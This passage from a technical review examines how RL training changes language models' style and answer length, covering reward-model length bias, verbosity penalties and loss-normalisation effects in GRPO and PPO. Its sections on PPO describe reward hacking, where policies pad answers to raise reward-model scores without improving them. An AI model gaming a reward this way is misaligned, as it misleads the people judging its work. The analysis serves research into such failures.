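In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to compare supervised fine-tuning directly with GRPO. Both kinds of training started from models that could already follow instructions and used reasoning problems derived from programming contests.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
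| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning most shifted words such as "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid", which Zhang and colleagues read as the phrasing of the training data. GRPO most shifted words such as "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO made targeted changes to reasoning and largely left style alone. This is plausible but uncertain, because the evidence is a pair of word clouds, and "sum" could be part of a calculation or a stock phrase.

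Part of the difference in numbers must come from the settings. GRPO ran for 190 steps and fine-tuning for about 1,500, and GRPO's learning rate was one-fifth as high. But p(1 − p) also predicts a difference in the same direction. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of a token the model would almost never write, because the token appears in the demonstration. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, so it rarely reinforces tokens that start far down the ranking.

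The reward in this experiment depended on whether the final answer was correct, so a polite opening had no effect on it. The visible changes were in words related to calculation. This is consistent with the claim that uniform credit doesn't create a preference for style when the reward doesn't depend on style. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a reward model does reward style, which would require the same comparison before and after training on human ratings.

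Counting shifted tokens can also misrepresent how much an answer has changed. In one of the GRPO runs, the average answer grew from about 850 to 1,330 tokens, although the reward depended only on correctness. A few changed choices, such as whether to start another step, can add hundreds of tokens that would have been likely under the original model in the same context. Correcting a date may change only one token in 300, but that token may matter more to the reader than all the rest.

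### Why the first tokens change most

Lin and colleagues also found that base and chat models differ less as an answer goes on. The KL divergence between their predictions was largest at the start, and soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked, on average, within the base model's top five. Most later work on this pattern concerns safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal isn't a surface feature, but the proposed explanations for the pattern apply to any choice a model makes, and two of them correspond to the two factors in p(1 − p) · D.

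Once an answer has begun "I cannot", a base model can already predict how a refusal continues. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that if the base model gives the next token a probability close to 1, supervised fine-tuning and DPO produce only a small gradient at that token. Their proof doesn't cover PPO or GRPO, but the factor p(1 − p) has the same effect in those algorithms.

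To check the premise, Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two Llama models assigned to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They acknowledge that the probability falls short of the near-certainty their theorem assumes, but argue that even 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, since many continuations mean the same thing. For a yes-or-no choice, p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5, so small probabilities of change can't be the whole explanation.

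Young shows that the gradient depends on how much the next token still changes the expected harm. It becomes zero once the text so far settles whether the answer is harmful, because D in the formula is then zero. A model that has already refused may be quite unsure whether to write "assist" or "help", but neither word changes whether the answer is harmful, so training doesn't favor either.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers an explanation based on token position. Early tokens become part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens is weaker. If this were the main cause, the changes should be concentrated at the start of the answer, regardless of its content.

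An experiment in *ShallowDefend* (2026) is evidence against that. The model was trained to write an assessment of the request first, and then a decision that determines how it will respond. The trained model's divergence from the untrained one was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The changes moved with the decision, as Young's account predicts. The experiment doesn't rule out some additional effect of position, and it covers only one kind of safety training.

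For human preferences more broadly, *Shallow Preference Signals* by Qi, Qiu and colleagues reports that the signal that distinguishes preferred answers often lies in the early tokens. They truncated preference data at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what was left. Early tokens can reveal quality as well as style, since a good answer often gets to the point at once. But if much of the score is predictable from the opening, choices made there have a large D compared with later ones.

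Openings also favour surface features through N, because the same opening choices recur often. The first token of an answer follows only the question, and a greeting or "Here are some" could follow almost any question. A hundred tokens later, the rollouts have diverged, and a choice in one may have no close counterpart in the others. Most later choices are therefore closer to the single fact in the table. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these studies tested it directly.

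### A study that finds no added effect from RLHF

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) disputes that training on preferences produces the typical style of AI text. The study covers 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The other 13 each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts. Mahapatra used a program to count 24 features, such as headings, bullets, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and compared their frequencies with those in human-written text. On average, headings were about 169 times as frequent as in the human text, bullets 31 times and numbered lists 19 times, while semicolons were 3 percent as frequent.

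The case against RLHF is based on four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the mean amplification ratio across the features.

| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% |

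Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training neither creates nor amplifies the effect is too strong. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but three of the four ratios more than doubled, and one rose thirteenfold. A test that can't distinguish a thirteenfold increase from chance has very little power, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that there is no effect.

The use of averages explains much of this weakness. The instruction-tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as its human baseline, in which headings were extremely rare. Headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the model's mean across 24 features, so the mean is almost useless for detecting a moderate, consistent rise in lists or stock phrases. Comparing each feature separately, on the same prompts, would have been more sensitive.

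The pairs are also a poor match for the question. The paper describes only the two Llama models as having had RLHF on top of instruction tuning, and their ratios moved in opposite directions. Even for those two, the paper compares the base model with the final one, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the demonstrations. The Mistral pair combines version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned one. All 15 prompts are for expository essays, on topics like remote work and renewable energy, where headings and lists would be common anyway.

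Mahapatra's explanation is more persuasive than the statistics against RLHF. People mostly ask language models for explanations, and explanatory writing has more headings and lists than human text in general, which also includes fiction and conversation. Mahapatra calls this context shift. Features such as headings and bullets also tend to recur, because after one the most likely continuation includes another. Base models already have some of the style before any preference training. The Llama 3.1 8B base model had the highest rate of "delve into" in the whole study, although the phrase is so rare in the human sample that the exact ratio to the human rate means little.

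These mechanisms would strengthen the signal-to-noise argument. If a base model asked for an essay already writes lists often, p for lists is well above zero when reinforcement learning starts. If one bullet commits the policy to a whole list, the reward for that list depends on a single early choice. Whether the reward then makes lists more frequent depends on D. Testing this requires comparing a fine-tuned model before and after training on ratings, rather than comparing it with the base model.

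## Length: what reward models learned to pay for and how far training followed

Singhal and colleagues made this kind of comparison for length in 2023. They measured the answers of supervised fine-tuned models before and after training them with PPO against a learned reward model. Earlier papers had noticed that answers grow longer during this training, but had mostly dismissed the growth as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues concluded that most of it comes from the reward model.

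They ran the experiment on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and the one written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as rejected without anyone comparing the two. All the policies and reward models started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models.

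### Weak preferences, strong correlations

The reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, even though length is a poor predictor of these preferences. Always picking the longer of two answers is right 55.7 percent of the time on WebGPT, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
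| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to the same question, calculated the correlation between their lengths and their scores, and averaged the result over many questions. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because each correlation compares only answers to the same question, it can't arise from some questions needing longer answers than others.

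Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity associated with the other. On WebGPT, roughly half the variation in scores among answers to the same question is therefore associated with length. The advantages depend on the differences between these scores, so length would account for roughly half of their variation too.

A 55.7 percent preference for longer answers in the labels can lead to a correlation of 0.72 between length and score, because the correlation measures how consistently the score follows length, not how much a longer answer is rewarded. Consider a reward model that has learned only to check which of two answers is longer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7 percent chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 0.23 between their scores. This is a modest reward for length and matches the labels, but length alone would determine the scores. The real WebGPT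 reward model was right 61.5 percent of the time, which isn't much better than the 55.7 percent that the length-only model would get. So it may not have exaggerated the raters' preference for length very much. A larger part of the problem could be how little else it had learned, which left the policy with few other ways to raise its score.

### Easy pairs and confident mistakes

To find out how the reward models came to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes through the data. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the difference over the second to fifth passes. They called this average the model's confidence on that pair. It is strongly positive when the model clearly ranks the two answers as the label does, and strongly negative when the model clearly ranks them the other way. They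 then grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated how often the longer answer was the preferred one in each group.

Most pairs had a confidence near zero, so the reward models had learned little from them. When a reward model strongly favored one answer, it was usually the longer one, both in pairs where raters had agreed and in pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favor length from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins, and that most of the data is too hard for them to learn much from.

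The grouping confirms that the scores depend on length but is weaker evidence of the cause. Any reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will match the label when the longer answer won and contradict it when the shorter one did, regardless of which pairs it learned this from.

Retraining on selected pairs is a better test. Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. If the easy pairs were the source of the length rule, the correlation with length should have dropped sharply. It did on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31, but it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three. When they instead removed the pairs in the middle of the range, the small remainder produced the same pattern again, which supports their account. The easy pairs seem to be enough to teach the rule, at least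 in that check, but on WebGPT the reward model also learned it from the harder pairs.

### Non-length reward gain

PPO training on these scores lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack figure probably understates the change, because the software stopped every answer at about 256 tokens and some of the published examples break off mid-sentence. On all three datasets, the trained policy's average answer was also longer than the average in the preference data, which was 169 tokens for WebGPT, 236 for Stack and 45 for RLCD. The reward model had probably been trained on fewer comparisons at these longer lengths.

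Scores rose as well, and Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the rise came from writing longer answers. Their measure, non-length reward gain, compares answers of similar length before and after training:

1. Sort the answers from both models into buckets by length, each 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the starting model's average score from the trained model's average score.
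3. Average these differences over the buckets, giving more weight to buckets that contain more answers.
4. Divide the result by the total rise in the average score.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two length buckets. The starting model writes 80 short answers that score 0 on average and 20 long ones that average 1. After training, it writes 20 short answers that average 0.1 and 80 long ones that average 1.1. The average score across all answers rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Within each bucket the gain is only 0.1, so the non-length share is one seventh, or 14 percent. The other 86 percent comes from writing long answers more often.

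| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2 percent for WebGPT is a rough estimate. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlap, so few buckets contain enough answers from both models to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the policy closer to its starting point. The non-length share of the gain was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

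Stack's larger share has at least two possible explanations. The starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, which left little room to gain reward by lengthening them. Technical answers may also have more features other than length that a reward model can learn.

The measure also attributes to length any gain from content that makes an answer longer. If the policy adds a correct and useful paragraph, the answer moves to a longer bucket, and the reward for that paragraph doesn't appear in the non-length gain. A non-length share of 2 percent therefore means that the reward model's scores hardly improved for answers of a given length. The other 98 percent may include reward for useful content as well as padding.

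### Training on length alone

If most of the gain comes from length, a reward that measures only length should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tried this, replacing the reward model's score with

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

L is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Regardless of content, an answer of the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. They also tried a version without the KL penalty, and a baseline without reinforcement learning, in which the starting model writes eight answers and the software keeps the longest.

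In AlpacaFarm, 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared each method's answers with the starting model's on 500 test questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the annotators preferred the method's answer, with the average length in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
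| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 questions, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the results for the learned reward and the length-only reward are too close to tell apart. A win rate of 58 percent over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

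PPO with a length-only reward must have improved something besides length, because annotators who simply preferred longer answers would have favored the longest-of-eight baseline. On WebGPT, that baseline's answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than the starting model's, while length-only PPO won 56 percent of the time with answers of 118 tokens. RLCD shows the same pattern.

Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition is an easy way to reach a target length, but the penalty discourages it, so the policy may have had to lengthen its answers with ordinary descriptive sentences, which the annotators liked. This fits the runs without the penalty, whose answers were longer on WebGPT and RLCD but won less often. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. PPO tends to concentrate a policy's probability on fewer tokens, so the trained model may simply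 have sampled fewer odd words than the starting model, which could improve its answers under almost any reward.

### Changing PPO

Singhal and colleagues also tried to prevent the growth. They made four changes to the PPO stage, one at a time:

- They tripled the coefficient of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They rescaled the rewards, subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation.
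- They subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward. On WebGPT, every additional 100 tokens cost one standard deviation of the reward.
- They left out rollouts above a length limit and put other rollouts from the same batch in their place, so that no update could reinforce the long ones.

In this table the simulated annotators compared each result with standard PPO, so 50 percent means the two were judged equally good. Average lengths are again in brackets. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

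| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled reward | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 44% (72) |
| Long rollouts left out | 48% (127) | Failed | Failed |

In every run that worked, answers still became longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO.

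On WebGPT, the run with rescaled rewards produced answers averaging 128 tokens, about 100 fewer than with standard PPO, and the annotators rated the two about equally. Yet the reward model gave the longer answers an average score of 0.25 and the shorter ones −0.05. So most of the extra text raised the measured reward without making the answers any better in the annotators' judgement, which is reward hacking as defined earlier. Any annotator bias towards length would have helped the longer answers, so it can't explain the tie.

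The failed runs are harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues take them as evidence that length matters, since PPO could not raise the reward when it could not lengthen the answers. That makes sense for the length penalty on WebGPT, where the reward model had learned little besides length. But the same penalty failed on Stack, where about half of the reward gain was unrelated to length. Leaving out long rollouts worked on WebGPT but failed on Stack and RLCD. Some of these failures may just be due to PPO's usual instability.

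### Changing the preference data

Changing the data had a larger effect, at least on Stack. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by length. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens, and randomly dropped pairs from each group until as many favoured the longer answer as the shorter one. In the balanced data, always picking the longer answer is no better than guessing.

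Balancing the WebGPT data by length reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 percent to 52.6, barely better than chance. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, so the loss of length as a cue doesn't explain the whole drop, but the drop suggests this reward model had learned little from the human comparisons apart from length.

On Stack, the balanced reward model was 61.9 percent accurate, down from 70 percent, and its correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with this reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57 percent of the time. This is the study's best evidence that the reward model caused the growth in length, because changing the preference data made the answers shorter while the update rule and starting policy stayed the same.

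Singhal and colleagues found consistent results in a smaller experiment with another kind of reward. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, in which a short refusal is often the preferred answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. When they trained models with DPO on the original three datasets, average lengths rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, so answers can get longer without PPO. These results don't rule out a smaller contribution from the way an algorithm averages its loss over tokens, which the next section discusses.

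Balancing didn't work on RLCD. The correlation between score and length stayed at 0.62, PPO still lengthened the answers, to 82 tokens, and the annotators preferred standard PPO. The reward model may have learned a feature that correlates with length. If the preferred replies in RLCD contain more concrete suggestions, for example, it could learn to reward suggestions even when length no longer predicts which reply is preferred. Among fresh samples from the policy, the replies with more suggestions would usually be longer.

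Singhal and colleagues also added training data unrelated to length. They labelled the rejected answer to a question as better than a good answer to a different question, which teaches the reward model that an answer should be on topic. With 25 percent more data of this kind, the correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. A reward model apparently depends less on length when it has something else that is easy to learn.

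The PPO results with these reward models were mixed. On Stack, the answers averaged 256 tokens, no shorter than with standard PPO, but the annotators preferred them 58 percent of the time. Balanced data did about as well with answers more than 100 tokens shorter. So the improvement on Stack probably came from what the reward models had learned about content, and brevity may have contributed little. On WebGPT, the extra data gave answers of 139 tokens that the annotators rated about the same as those of standard PPO. On RLCD, it gave longer and worse answers than standard PPO.

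### Small models, a biased judge and useful length

All of these experiments used small models, and a larger reward model might learn more about content. Singhal and colleagues checked this by training reward models with 13 billion parameters, and accuracy improved only slightly. This result supports their conclusion for these datasets, but it is weak evidence about much larger reward models or more carefully collected data.

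A more serious objection is that the simulated annotators may themselves favour long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4 tends to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. In one experiment it describes, GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may share this bias, and they put more weight on other measurements. The correlations, the changes in length and the non-length reward gain do not involve the annotators. The length-only experiment does, and a biased judge would have inflated its win rates. But the annotators' preference for the short answers from balanced Stack data goes against the bias, as does the tie on WebGPT.

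One objection is that longer answers win because they contain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides answer quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers properties such as trustworthiness, and information mass, which does depend on length. The study measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question. According to Borisov and colleagues, it concludes that longer answers win more often mainly because of their information mass. If so, a rater who often picks the longer answer may have no preference for length itself.

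This is plausible and fits how people read, but a false statement can be just as hard to predict as a true one, so information mass in this sense isn't the same as useful information. In one RLCD conversation from Singhal and colleagues' appendix, a user who wants to make Italian ice at home asks whether an ice shaver is necessary. Before PPO, the model recommended one because it makes fine shavings. After PPO, it added a helpful note that a blender or food processor would also work and a nonsensical warning that ice can become "too frozen" if you process it too much. A reward model that mostly follows length would reward both additions, because both make the answer longer.

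### Newer reward models

These results are for reward models from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see how well this has worked: an older one from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa language model, and four newer ones at or near the top of a current leaderboard.

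Their experiment uses school mathematics problems, because a correct solution stays correct when it becomes longer. For each problem, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write many solutions, then picked one correct and one wrong solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and detail, averaging 477 words. Fein and colleagues checked how often each reward model scored the concise correct solution above the wrong one, and how often it did so for the verbose version. If a reward model's scores depended only on correctness, the two percentages would be the same.

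| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of about the same length. When the correct solution was much longer, it chose that solution 84 percent of the time, evidently because of the length. The four newer models showed the opposite tendency. They were fairly good at recognising a correct solution, but less so when it was verbose. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81 percent to 56 percent, not far above chance, so padding a correct solution often made it lose to a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training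 data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have pushed some reward models too far the other way.

The penalty for verbosity is troubling because it can outweigh the difference between a right and a wrong solution. Lower scores for the expanded solutions may still be partly justified. A small language model can make mistakes when it expands a solution to almost three times its length, which should lower the score. Also, 477 words is a lot for a school mathematics problem, so a preference for the shorter of two correct solutions would be reasonable.

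The same reward models behave differently when answers vary in length naturally. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers from a small Llama model to each of 512 general questions and calculated the correlation between score and length within each set, a measure close to the one Singhal and colleagues had used. The correlation was 0.17 for the DeBERTa model and ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 for the four newer models, with three of the four still slightly positive. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, penalised the padded mathematics solutions, but its scores had a correlation of 0.13 with length on general questions. A reward model can favour somewhat longer answers within the range a policy normally produces and still penalise extreme padding, so a single figure for its length bias can mislead.

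These correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 found in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and sampled answers. Still, at a correlation of 0.13, length accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in scores, compared with about half on WebGPT. A policy trained against such a reward model should gain much less reward from lengthening its answers.

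Penalizing length during training can also reduce accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with rewards from the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. Without a length penalty, the trained model's answers averaged 204 tokens, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions was no worse than before training. With the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, and accuracy on those questions was 41 percent, compared with 56 percent without the penalty.

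Finished assistants still differ widely in how much they write. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 of them 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as the name of Australia's capital or a one-line command, and counted the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer. The median excess varied about tenfold across models. Preferences in the training data are one possible reason, but developers also choose different demonstrations and instructions, and the benchmark can't separate these causes because it measures only the finished assistants.

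## Length changes caused by the update rule itself

Answers can grow longer even when the reward does not depend on length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad mathematics problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, but the answers still became longer. The experiment was small, and chance drift could explain part of the increase. However, the usual implementations of both PPO and GRPO make the size of an update depend on the answer's length.

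### Dividing the loss by length

GRPO divides each answer's part of the policy gradient by the number of tokens in the answer. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, its update for a group of G answers is

(1/G) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ / Lᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢ,ₜ)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, Lᵢ is its length in tokens, and yᵢ,ₜ is its token at position t. If the advantage is −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Training therefore penalizes each token of a bad answer less when the answer is long. When the advantage is +1, dividing by length reinforces each token of a good answer more when the answer is short.

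Dividing by an answer's length Lᵢ gives every answer the same total weight, but it has the same effect as replacing the answer's advantage Aᵢ with Aᵢ / Lᵢ. The policy therefore learns as if a wrong 1,000-token answer were a tenth as bad as a wrong 100-token answer.

The division doesn't always favour longer answers. Suppose that half of the short answers and half of the long answers to a question are correct. The weights of +0.01 and −0.01 on the short answers average to zero, as do the smaller weights on the long answers, so training favours neither length overall. The division affects length partway through an answer, when the text so far makes success or failure likely. If the text contains a mistake that makes failure likely, stopping soon gives a weight near −0.01 and continuing for another 900 tokens gives one near −0.001, so training favours continuing. If the text is nearly certain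 to lead to a correct answer, training favours finishing quickly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying R1-Zero, a DeepSeek reasoning model whose answers kept growing during training, which many people had read as a sign of better reasoning. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including the widely used libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl. All five divided the loss by the answer's length, which PPO's formula does not do. This mismatch predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the division is a habit from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by that length is harmless.

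Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. It also stops dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, sums the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens, which gives each token equal weight.

The table compares the three rules for a group with two correct and two incorrect answers, where each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The size of the advantage is 1 throughout, to isolate the effect of the divisor.

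| Rule | Divisor | Weight per token, 100-token answer | Weight per token, 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's own length | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | The group's average length, 550 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Practical advice on length bias is inconsistent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, attributes the bias to giving all tokens equal weight. It recommends averaging within each answer first and says this is the problem Dr. GRPO solves, but Dr. GRPO removes that averaging.

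*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) supports the guide's point about balance. It shows that when all tokens count equally and the wrong answers are longer than the right ones, the wrong answers dominate the update. The paper also calls this a bias. But with a constant divisor, the update still follows the gradient of the expected reward on average, so the imbalance is better understood as a source of instability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier.

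### How large the effect is

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, answer length and reward rose together under both rules. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. The comparison suggests that dividing by answer length caused part of the growth. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation, which shifts weight away from questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves, and this could also affect length.

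*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) measured the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately. The paper trained a model of the same size with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Correct answers stayed about the same length or grew slightly. Incorrect answers first became shorter and then much longer, even as their number fell. The paper concludes that incorrect answers caused most of the growth in average length.

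They also trained a model only on its own correct answers. Its incorrect answers on the test puzzles remained about as long as its correct ones, so the growth seems to depend on learning from failures. But this comparison changed the training data, not the divisor. Puzzle difficulty may also explain the difference. The model trained on correct answers alone solved 54 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 71 percent for GRPO, so the puzzles that GRPO still failed were probably harder on average and may have called for longer attempts.

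In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the effect modest in GRPO because updates from above-average and below-average answers roughly balance in each step. This is plausible given the cancellation described above, but they did not test it by training GRPO with and without the division.

They found a stronger effect in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). GSPO also divides by length, but it clips whole answers, whereas GRPO clips individual tokens. Once an answer's average probability per token has moved too far, the whole answer drops out of the update. The commonly used limits are tighter for below-average answers, so more of those drop out. The remaining update comes mostly from above-average answers, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

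Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images and diagrams, changing only the loss function between runs. Answers became longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. When they added harder mathematics problems, answers became longer under GSPO too, so the training questions can outweigh the divisor's effect on length.

Their correction multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. The table gives average lengths on validation questions.

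| Model | GSPO | GSPO with the division cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |

Both models also became more accurate. Removing the division made answers at least 50 percent longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment. These results are compatible because the division shortens good answers and lengthens bad ones, so the net change depends on which kind has more influence on the update.

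Correcting the divisor does not keep answers short. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO's token average and no length penalty. On a set of competition problems, its answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens and 19.5 percent were correct. The best run with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7 percent right. However, when they sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often in the models that wrote longer answers, even where average accuracy was not higher. Some of the growth in reasoning models' answers therefore probably reflects a real benefit of working for longer.

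### How PPO fades the final reward

In PPO, the parameter λ can affect length even without a division, because it reduces how much later changes in the critic's forecast count towards a token's advantage. The last of these changes is the gap between the final reward and the critic's last forecast. With no discount, a token k steps before the end receives that gap multiplied by λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the multiplier is 0.60 for a token 10 steps before the end and 0.08 for one 50 steps before.

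Suppose every answer scores −0.5 and the critic always predicts 0. A token that ends the answer has an advantage of −0.5. A token that instead begins another 50 tokens of text has an advantage of only about −0.04, because the score's effect on a token shrinks with the token's distance from the end of the answer. Training therefore makes ending the answer less likely. If every answer scored +0.5, the same shrinkage would make ending more likely.

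Fatemi and colleagues derive a related result for the average loss. Let R be the gap between the final reward and the critic's last forecast, and T the answer's length. The multipliers 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95, however long the answer is. Averaged over the answer, the loss is then approximately

−R / (T · (1 − λ))

plus an error from the critic's earlier forecasts. With R at −0.5, this gives 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when rewards are negative and shorter ones when they are positive. The T in this formula comes from averaging the loss over the answer, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code. The fading is a separate cause, as the example with the critic at 0 shows.

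Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, arguing that a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. That is true of the loss's value, but training follows its gradient, and each token's share of the gradient is smaller in a longer answer. Fatemi and colleagues still predict, as Liu and colleagues do, that under GRPO negative advantages lengthen answers and positive ones shorten them.

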